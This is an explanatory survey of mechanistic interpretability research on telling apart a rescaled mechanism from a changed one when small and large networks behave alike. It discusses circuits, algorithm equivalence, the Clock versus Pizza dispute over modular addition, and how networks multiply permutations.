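# Detecting a change of internal mechanism between small and large neural networks that behave alike

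## What counts as a changed mechanism and what counts as a rescaled one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the layout of the network, but not the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, and nobody can work out that method just by looking at the parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by finding the quantities the network computes on the way to an answer and the parts that compute them.

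Working out a network's mechanism is slow, and it gets slower as networks grow. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list computing power, researcher time and experimental complexity among its demands. Researchers therefore often study a small model and hope that their explanation also holds for a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, state that analysis of the small model also explains the large one if someone can show that the two share an interpretation.

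A small and a large model can give the same answers on a test whether the large one computes them in the same way, in the same way with more parts, or in a different way. The last case is dangerous because an explanation that was correct for the small model is wrong for the large one, and comparing test scores would not reveal the error.

### The parts of a network

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and unlike the parameters, they change with the input. Each position in a list is a neuron. Width is the length of the list, and depth is the number of layers. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper.

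Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that stream twice. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

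h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have made their addition. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or replace a single one and watch what happens to the output. This is ablation, and much of the field rests on it.

Single neurons are poor units of study because one neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations (often directions in activation space) that each track one concept and influence the output. One hypothesis is that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which causes some interference between the features. If so, Bereska and Gavves explain, a network resembles a compressed copy of a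 larger, sparser one. A wider network could then represent the same features with less interference.

Finally, a network's parameters start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks. The size of that difference is the seed baseline, and a difference between a small and a large model means little until it is compared with that baseline.

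### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can agree in their outputs, representations, circuits or algorithms. They agree in their outputs if they give the same answers on a stated set of inputs. Their representations are the patterns of activations that their layers produce over those inputs. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that suffices to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that a person would write down to describe what the circuit does.

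A small and a large network that agree at one of these levels may still differ at the next, and there is evidence of this at every level.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two tiny networks that behave identically. In one, the signal travels from input to output along a single chain of units, while in the other it passes through every remaining unit. When the answer appears, both networks give each answer with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

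Trained networks behave similarly to that artificial pair. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then ran interchange interventions, in which they overwrote the activations of a chosen set of units with the values that a different input produces and checked whether the answer switched to match that input. The smallest set that passed this check more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The pattern repeats in language models. Two models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters both recalled a set of facts with 100% accuracy, one with a circuit of two attention heads and the other with three.

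Representations are no better a guide to whether the mechanism has changed. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that tie similar representations to shared interpretations, but the bounds still allow what they call a collision, in which networks running different algorithms have similar representations. Separately trained models also sometimes converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, which Barez and colleagues call weak universality. In strong universality, the encodings converge too. They find more support for the weak version and report that recent studies have found the similarity scores behind the strong version fragile. A list of features doesn't settle what a representation contains either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way.

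Even identifying a circuit may not settle which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different circuits inside this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and for a given circuit, several assignments of logic gates to neurons were consistent with the activations. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. Both algorithms passed a strict causal test at several locations in the network. The test requires that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing its supposed counterpart in the network.

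If one network supports two algorithms, two analysts can report different algorithms for it, so a difference between the reports on a small and a large model may come from the analysts. Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so it is unclear how common this problem is there, but there is no obvious reason for it to be milder in larger models.

### Rescaled and changed

A mechanism consists of the intermediate quantities that a network computes for a task and the operations that link them to the output. Barez and colleagues define the term similarly. A rescaled mechanism uses the same quantities and operations but with more components, more copies or finer precision. A changed mechanism produces the same outputs through different intermediate quantities or operations.

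Suppose a theatre manager wants to know how many people are in the hall. On quiet nights, one usher counts people as they enter through the only open door. On busy nights, four ushers count at four doors and the manager adds up their totals. This is the same method, rescaled. If the manager instead counts the empty seats and subtracts them from the hall's capacity, the answer is the same but the method has changed, because it uses a quantity (the number of empty seats) that the ushers never compute.

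The difference matters because the methods fail on different nights. If someone leaves early, the ushers' count is wrong and the seat count is right, and the reverse is true if someone stands in the aisle. On nights when neither happens, both methods give the same total, so comparing totals can't show which one the manager used.

Sun and Toneva note an example of a rescaled mechanism from earlier work on Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes trained on the same data. On a task where a model must work out from a sentence which of two people receives something, larger models need circuits with more components even where the interpretation stays constant. Sun and Toneva also give an example of a changed mechanism, using transformers they wrote by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and inspect the order, while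 others count and look for duplicates. Trained networks can also differ in mechanism, and the best-known case is the procedures called Clock and Pizza for adding numbers on a dial.

He and colleagues found two heads in the smaller model and three in the larger one, but this difference alone does not establish whether the mechanism changed. The third head may duplicate work that two heads do in the smaller model, or it may compute something new. The count can also vary between models of the same size. In models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads, He and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move the count between two and three when they required a success rate above 95%. In one model the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy did not change. The count depends on a threshold,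 so a small shift near the threshold changes it by a whole head. The result shows that equal accuracy does not determine the circuit, but it does not show that the larger model uses a changed mechanism.

### The verdict depends on the level of description

Even the example of the four ushers is open to dispute. On a busy night the manager adds up four totals, and on a quiet night there is nothing to add. This addition could count as a new operation or as a detail of how the theatre does its counting.

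Computer scientists have argued over this question about algorithms. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, maintain that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while the other, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, subtracts repeatedly. The subtracting version takes more steps, and a child who cannot yet divide can carry it out, yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that stores the number five as five marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ.

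Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats an algorithm as the set of all programs that are essentially the same, and offers rules for deciding which programs belong to the same set. For instance, swapping the order of two unrelated steps leaves the algorithm unchanged. He concedes that the choice of rules is subjective, and that every choice falls somewhere between treating each program as a different algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm.

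Sun and Toneva show that neural networks have the same two extremes. At one extreme, a network is described as a single box that turns inputs into outputs, and the description fits every network with the same outputs. At the other, it is described by its complete circuit, with only one permitted way of matching parts, and the description fits only networks with identical weights. So any two models with the same outputs share a mechanism at a coarse enough level, and any two separately trained models will in practice differ at a fine enough one. A report that the mechanism "changed with scale" is therefore not very informative without a level of description.

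Blass and colleagues tie the choice of level to purpose. For example, a programmer with little memory to spare has reason to distinguish two programs that a mathematician would treat as the same. The purpose here is to find out whether a claim about a small model holds for a large one, so the sensible level is the one at which the claim was made. Someone who plans to switch off a particular head needs the models to match head by head, while someone who wants to predict errors on unfamiliar inputs needs them to match only in their intermediate quantities, wherever the heads are. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similarly pragmatic standard, on which an explanation need only support prediction or control. That standard makes some of the ambiguity they found harmless, though it doesn't remove it.

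Blass and colleagues also describe how small changes to an algorithm can add up to a different one. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element as a pivot and splitting the list around it. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five instead of three seems a trivial change, as does using seven instead of five. But if the number grows until the median covers the entire list, finding the pivot is nearly as hard as sorting, and the result is hardly quicksort, even though no single step changed the algorithm. A series of models, each a little larger than the one before, could change in the same way. Matching every model to its neighbour does not establish that the smallest matches the largest, so those two need to be compared directly.

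### What should carry over from one model to another

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that researchers say in which respect they expect a finding to generalise. He lists five:

- function: components in both models do the same job;
- position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
- development: they form at a similar point in training;
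- relations: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configuration: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimal standard and the other four as additional evidence. In the terms used above, function and relations come closest to the mechanism, because a head can move to another layer or form later in training without changing what the network computes.

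He tried the scheme on a simple component, the attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured attention at 16 points in training. The timing was regular. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to every model explained 95% of the variation. Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. The location was much less regular. Even among seeds of the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some and in layer 4 in others.

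The average correlation of 0.95 between the timing curves of models of different design is less impressive than it sounds, because curves that all start low, climb and level off will correlate highly whatever causes them. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what the network does with the result. He says this is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function, so his own minimal standard remains untested here. The study does show that a comparison by layer number would have found differences between networks that differ only in their seed.

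### Two errors, and the tools that make them

Once the level is fixed, a tool can err in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, reporting a changed mechanism when the mechanism has only been rescaled. Researchers then waste work analysing the large model from scratch when the old account would have served. The tool can also miss a change, which is usually worse, because researchers then trust an explanation that no longer applies.

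The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a test reports. For a detector of change, a positive is a reported difference, so a false positive is a false alarm. For a similarity score, a positive is a reported match, so a false positive is a missed change. Sun and Toneva's test belongs with the similarity scores, because it assumes by default that the two models do not share an interpretation, and a positive result means that they do. A low false-positive rate for such a test means that it seldom reports a match when the models differ, not that it seldom raises false alarms.

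The available tools fall into six families. Similarity scores summarize how alike two representations are in a single number. Model stitching feeds one model's activations, through a trained map, into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. Shared feature dictionaries describe both models' activations with one list of features, so researchers can look for features that help reconstruct only one model's activations. Circuit comparison finds the components each model needs for a task and compares their roles. Equivalence tests estimate whether two models share an algorithm without anyone having to specify it. Learning coefficients measure how quickly the volume of nearby parameters with low loss (the measure of error used in training) shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Researchers track these coefficients through training to find the stages at which internal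 structure forms.

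## Modular addition and the dispute over how many algorithms solve it

The best-studied candidate for a changed mechanism comes from a very small task, modular addition. This is addition in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. The networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) received two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and had to output a + b mod 59, the remainder after dividing the sum by 59.

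There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The team trained each network on 80% of them, tested it on the rest, and discarded any network that got a test question wrong. The remaining networks are equally accurate, yet Zhong and colleagues concluded that some of them use different algorithms. They also found that widening a network can switch it from one algorithm to the other. If they are right, scale alone can change a network's mechanism without changing its accuracy. In 2025 a group centred on McGill University replied that the networks all use the same algorithm.

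### The Clock

Most of the networks in the dispute are transformers with a single layer. Each number first becomes an embedding, a list of activations (128 of them in the standard setup) whose values come from training. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the embeddings lie on circles. Seen in the right plane, the 59 numbers form a ring, and the number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

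The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, and with k = 17, each number is 17 places further around than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. It outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 candidate answers c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

The Clock gets from the circle to the logits by adding angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found it in an ordinary transformer. The network multiplies the coordinates of a and b together and combines the products according to the school identities

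cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,
sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to a + b. The network then compares this point with the position of each candidate c, which gives the logit

cos(w(a+b−c)).

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other candidate. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input.

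### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues removed that source of multiplication by training a transformer with constant attention, which mixes the two embeddings in fixed proportions whatever the input. The model still reached perfect accuracy, and they worked out that it used a different algorithm.

The Pizza averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them. The average is the midpoint between a and b, and it lies inside the circle at

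cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line, or thin pair of pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. The midpoint gives half the angle of a + b, and the first factor can be negative, which flips it to the other side of the centre. The MLP fixes both problems by doubling the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, the operation in these MLPs that replaces negative numbers by zero. The logit comes out as

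|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's logit times an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The Pizza therefore gives both sums the same logits, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a dial with 59 positions, but some come close. For w = 2π/59 the factor is about 0.999 when a − b = 1 and about 0.027 when a − b = 29.

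The right answer still has the highest logit in both cases, so a perfect Pizza is as accurate as a perfect Clock, but the Pizza's margin is much smaller for some sums. With a single circle of frequency 1, the Clock's logit for the right answer exceeds the next highest by 0.0057 for every pair. The Pizza's margin is almost the same when a − b = 1 but drops to 0.00015 when a − b = 29, so a little noise could change the answer.

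Additional circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. The main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For a pair that differs by 29, the extra factor is only 0.08 on the circle with frequency 3, but 0.44 and 0.39 on the other two.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The formulas predict two differences that researchers can measure.

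*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two responses over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. The responses are the same if the network uses only the average of the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one then depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

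*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b. It is calculated by taking the standard deviation of this logit across all pairs with the same difference, averaging over the differences, and dividing by the standard deviation across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues take low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as grounds for ruling out a Clock.

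They also intervened on the networks using what they call circle isolation. They erased everything from the embeddings except one or a few circles and ran the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The ordinary network kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and with one, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is stronger evidence than the two measures because the errors appear where the Pizza's formula predicts them.

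With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75.5%. The second figure gives the Clock little support, because the Clock formula should explain about 0.81 of the variance even in a flawless Pizza. The average of |cos| over a full turn is 2/π and its average square is 1/2, which gives (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 ≈ 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this overlap on artificial logits, where each algorithm's formulas explain 0.81 of the variance produced by the other. A better test is how much more variance the Pizza formula explains when added to a fit that already contains the Clock's terms. The increase is 0.19 for an artificial Pizza, and at most 0.0012 for the networks trained in that study.

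### How width moves the boundary

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between the two designs. A setting called the attention rate, α, mixes the learned attention pattern with the constant one:

attention used = α · learned pattern + (1 − α) · constant pattern.

They trained one-layer transformers with attention rates α from 0 to 1, first with a residual stream of width 128 and then with widths from 32 to 512. The MLP grew with the residual stream. The networks were mostly Pizzas at low attention rates and mostly Clocks at high ones. The boundary between the two was nearly straight, and it moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider.

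If a network's attention rate puts it just on the Clock side of the boundary, widening the network while keeping everything else the same shifts the boundary and leaves the network on the Pizza side. The wider network is then more likely to use the Pizza algorithm, with the same 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens because a wider MLP and wider linear maps can do more, while each attention weight is still a single number.

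This is the most direct evidence that width can change a mechanism, but it has limits. The boundary does not reach an attention rate of 1, the rate of an ordinary transformer, at any width tested. When the team extrapolated to a width of 1,024 at full attention, they found a Pizza only "after several tries", with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This shows that such a network can exist, but not that it is typical. The boundary is also a statistical fit to many separately trained networks, some of which may combine Clock circles and Pizza circles. Comparing one narrow network with one wide network would therefore require a baseline for variation between seeds.

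A bigger limit is that the boundary covers only networks with circular embeddings, and just 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had them. The share was 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for networks with two, three and four layers. The examples shown of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, and the team left their algorithms for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Part of this discrepancy may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict filter, which requires the four main directions of the embeddings to match pure waves almost perfectly.

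Training time matters too, because in one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early on and then gradually dissolved. A partly trained large network could therefore look like a Pizza when compared with a fully trained small one, even if both would end up as Clocks.

### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles the angle, but this did not show how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, for constant-attention transformers with 512 neurons in the MLP. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an offset that sets which direction on the circle activates it most. Leaving aside the extra factor, the neuron computes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] and adds this, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the logit of each candidate c. The angle doubles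 because the output phase is twice the input phase.

The phases of the neurons spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of these, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

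Under this account, widening the MLP would rescale the mechanism without changing it. A wider MLP has more neurons, so it computes the same integral more precisely, using more and thinner rectangles. The neuron counts of a narrow and a wide Pizza network would therefore differ greatly even though the calculation is the same.

Yip and colleagues also noticed something odd. In their networks, which had no learned attention and should be Pizzas, the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). They traced the mismatch to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at double the main one. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

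−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's logit where the Pizza is weakest. Adding it with a weight of about 0.42 would keep the combined factor between roughly 0.42 and 0.72, whereas the plain Pizza's factor runs from 0 to 1. The logits would then look much more like a Clock's, even though the network doesn't multiply the two embeddings.

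Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction. Each Pizza circle came with an "accompanying" circle of double the frequency, whose formula reduces to the expression above. These circles contributed little in their finished network, and they guessed that weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, had removed them. Yip and colleagues used a much smaller weight decay setting (0.01 against 2), which may be why the correction remained in their networks. If so, a training setting unrelated to the algorithm's central step can make a Pizza's logits more like a Clock's.

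### The reply: one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two implementations of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to solve one large problem in modular arithmetic through several small ones. For example, many numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13.

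The theorem applies only when the dial size splits into factors, and 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version. A neuron of frequency k is active when the answer falls within an arc of its circle, which narrows the candidates to the numbers on that arc (an "approximate coset"). Circles of other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order, so their arcs contain different numbers. Once several arcs overlap, only the right answer has strong support from all of them.

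How many circles does this take? They prove that a number proportional to the logarithm of the dial size is enough. For a dial of size n with m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Setting n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 gives m > 3.3. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of producing a lead of more than 0.4, when the highest possible logit is 4. Earlier studies of networks with trained embeddings reported three to seven frequencies, which is consistent with this result.

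McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and many training settings. A wave in a plus a wave in b closely fit nearly every first-layer neuron, and replacing the neurons with these fits usually preserved accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the dial size, as predicted. On a dial with 66 positions, which is not a prime number, the networks more often used frequencies that divide 66 and so produce exact groups of the kind the theorem uses.

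This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but it is less directly at odds with Zhong and colleagues than it may appear, because McCracken and colleagues' claim concerns a coarser level of description. They compare their algorithm to a graph search method that one programmer can write with a queue and another with a linked list, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. Some differences between architectures also remain. In the later layers of deeper transformers, many neurons needed an additional term that depends directly on a + b, whereas waves in a and b alone were enough for the MLPs.

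### The disc and the torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a second paper from the group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks have the same circuits, with geometrically equivalent representations. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, they took all the first-layer MLP neurons that share a frequency and recorded their activations, before the ReLU, for every pair of inputs. Each of the 3,481 pairs is then a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and they examined the shape these points form.

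In both networks the points formed a flat disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Adding two points on a circle, which is the Pizza's first step, produces this shape. A Clock should have produced a ring, since it keeps only the angle of a + b. The team also trained two simpler networks without attention. An MLP that adds the two embeddings also gave a disc, while one that concatenates them, placing one after the other, gave a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance in the torus.

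Their Theorem 4.1 explains why these two shapes appear. It assumes that each neuron computes a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R).

Only the phases φ_L and φ_R vary from neuron to neuron. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the neurons are weighted sums of two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, so the shape is a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons are weighted sums of four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the position of a on one circle and b on another, which together define a point on a torus. Adding the matching coordinates of the torus gives the disc, which is why the team treats both as members of one family.

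To find out which case occurs in practice, they trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked at or near such inputs, while in the concatenating MLP the peaks were spread widely. They compared these distributions using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was about 0.03 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either and the concatenating MLP.

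### What each side has shown

The Clock algorithm was supposed to multiply the two embeddings before their information reached the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a strong case that the released Clock network mostly does not do this, so anyone who took "Clock" to mean that the first-layer neurons track the angle of a + b would be wrong about that network.

The theorem supports the argument against a Clock less than it seems to. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that a Clock representation cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem already assumes that each neuron carries a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes the product of waves that a Clock needs. The argument therefore rests on the measurements, which do not fully rule out a Clock. In the ordinary transformers, some first-layer neurons also carried a term that depends on the sum of the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja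 and colleagues describe attention in these models as a weak source of non-linearity and treat the term as minor, but a direction with under 1% of the variance can still affect the logits if later weights amplify it.

Some evidence suggests that something like this happens. The same paper recomputes the two measures from Zhong and colleagues over all combinations of a, b and c, whereas the original work sampled 100 combinations for gradient symmetricity.

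| Network | Shape in the first layer | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP that adds the embeddings | disc | high | low |
| Transformer with constant attention | disc | overlaps with ordinary attention, closer to the adding MLP | overlaps with ordinary attention, closer to the adding MLP |
| Transformer with ordinary attention | disc | spread widely between the extremes | spread widely between the extremes |
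| MLP that concatenates the embeddings | torus | low | high |

The two kinds of transformer overlap on both measures, so neither measure can always classify a single network. The groups still differ, by about 0.21 on distance irrelevance and 0.77 on gradient symmetricity, using the same statistic as for the phases. The paper's table labels the second gap very strong, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics". A shared disc also does not explain the circle isolation result, in which a Clock's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

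The concatenating MLP also poses a problem for Zhong and colleagues. It has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so both measures would label it a Clock. Yet it has no attention, and each of its first-layer neurons just adds a wave in a to a wave in b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the phases for the two inputs are independent and evenly spread, a ReLU network of this kind gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as it gets wider. Averaging over all the phases removes the separate positions of a and b and leaves only a + b − c, so the logits take the Clock's form, cos(w(a+b−c)), without a factor for the distance between the inputs.

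A low distance irrelevance is therefore reasonable evidence for a Pizza, but a high one is weak evidence for a Clock, because a torus can also produce it. Yip and colleagues' logits suggest that a Pizza corrected by a second frequency can too. Gradient symmetricity does not distinguish a Clock from a torus, but it is better at identifying the corrected Pizza, because a network that receives only the sum of the embeddings responds equally to both embeddings, whatever frequencies it uses.

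Removing everything outside the disc from a released Clock's first-layer activations, then measuring the logits again, would do much to settle the matter. If distance irrelevance stayed near 0.85, later steps would be producing the Clock's pattern from a Pizza's first layer, and the two networks would share more than Zhong and colleagues thought. If it fell towards 0.17, the Clock's pattern would depend on the small part of the activations that was removed.

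Papers from 2026 have not settled the dispute. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer's method as the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that one task has several solutions, but also cites the unifying account. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still uses distance irrelevance, and its networks score between 0.976 and 0.990. These scores are evidence against a Pizza but, given the torus, are not enough to identify a Clock.

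The width boundary is in a similar position, because the reply did not repeat the runs that varied embedding width and attention rate together. It neither confirms nor refutes the shift, but it does change how the shift should be described. The shift may be a gradual decline in how much attention contributes to a first layer that was already mostly adding embeddings. The claim that a narrow network's first-layer neurons add two waves would probably still hold if the network were widened, but a claim about which sums have the smallest margins might not, because a wider network on the Pizza side of the boundary would have much smaller margins on pairs that are nearly opposite each other.

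## Other tasks on which equally accurate networks work differently

Researchers had a similar dispute about how networks multiply permutations, the task closest to modular addition, but they were largely describing the same neurons. On three tasks with longer inputs, the networks themselves work differently, and the difference shows on unfamiliar inputs.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group S5, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to give the product of each pair. Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends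 on the second, then applies ReLU. The output layer turns the results into a logit for each of the 120 candidate answers.

Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using group representations, which are mathematical objects and not the patterns of activations that the word "representation" has meant so far. A group representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the logit

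tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is highest when abc⁻¹ leaves every object in place, which means c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

In the main network, two group representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One shows whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, consists of 4 × 4 matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than guessing would give.

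In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and another 100 on the permutations of six objects. Nearly every neuron gave almost the same value to all the permutations within a block, called a coset. One such block contains all the permutations that send object 1 to position 5. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from the odd-even part.

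A typical neuron in these networks detects whether the product of the two permutations sends object 1 to position 5. Its value depends only on the position to which the first permutation sends object 1 and the position from which the second permutation sends an object to position 5. The neuron has a number for each of the five positions (for example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4), and it subtracts one position's number from the other's. The result is zero if the two positions are the same, which means that the product sends object 1 to position 5. Checking all 25 combinations of object and position identifies the product.

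ReLU also gives zero for negative results, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which doesn't turn negative results into zero, and the networks kept 100% accuracy while their loss fell. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement. They also proved that the number of cosets shared by c and ab can correlate with the trace in Chughtai and colleagues' formula, so a good fit to the logits supports both accounts.

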